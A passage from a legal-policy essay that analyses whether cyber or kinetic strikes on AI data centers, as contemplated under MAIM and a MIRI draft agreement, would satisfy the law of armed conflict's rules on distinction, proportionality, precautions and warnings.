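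Moffet and Travers argue that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate, since a missile cannot separate military servers from a hospital's. They also argue that cutting off software that runs water supplies may breach the special protection for things civilians need to survive. Under Just Security's less strict analysis, a strike on a shared site could still be lawful if the harm was not excessive.

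A cluster used only for training would probably serve few hospitals or banks, so destroying it might cause little incidental harm. But proportionality matters only if the cluster is a lawful target, and a civilian building is still a civilian object when it is empty. Power plants, which are also on MAIM's escalation ladder, are more likely to supply homes and hospitals. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued warrants for Russia's former defense minister and its top general over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. According to WTOP, the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that even where an installation was a military objective, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. The way a raid is carried out could therefore expose a leader to war crimes charges, even if a single raid would not lead to charges of aggression.

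The duty to take precautions may also require an attacker to hack a data center instead of bombing it, if hacking would achieve the same result with less harm. This fits MAIM's preference for cyberattacks. CCDCOE's *Military objectives* notes that lawyers disagree about whether merely manipulating data is an "attack", so the rules on targets may be looser for cyberattacks.

### What the proposals say about protecting civilians

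The MIRI draft requires minimizing civilian harm only where practical. This is close to the law on precautions, which requires only feasible ones and takes military considerations into account. The problem is that the draft also makes this duty "subject to mission requirements", whereas the rule of proportionality requires a commander to call off an attack that would cause excessive harm, even if the mission then fails. The draft separately requires Protective Actions to be proportionate, which a careful government could read as supplying the missing limit.

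The law of armed conflict also requires effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The draft's public statement would come too late, because it is due only once the action begins. An attacker might argue that the exception applies because a warning would give the developer time to copy the model elsewhere.

More seriously, the draft lists chip clusters and AI facilities as targets without requiring any military use. The draft could state that the law of armed conflict still applies, which would be true anyway. But if possible future military use does not make a cluster a military objective, that statement would rule out many of the strikes the draft is meant to allow.

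MAIM's advice to build large data centers far from cities is easier to reconcile with the law. States at war must take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from attacks, including by keeping military objectives away from crowded areas. Klonowska and Schmitt point out in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that where data centers are built in peacetime may determine how much danger civilians face later. Distance protects people in cities from fire and explosions, but a strike could still harm patients at a hospital 1,000 km away that keeps its records on the data center's servers.

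Keeping military and civilian work in separate buildings would protect that patient better. When North Korea attacked South Korea's dedicated military data center in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Separate buildings would also help rivals tell dangerous projects from consumer services, which is another aim of MAIM. A remote site that only trained frontier models could be destroyed with little harm to anyone outside it, but its location would not make it a military objective.
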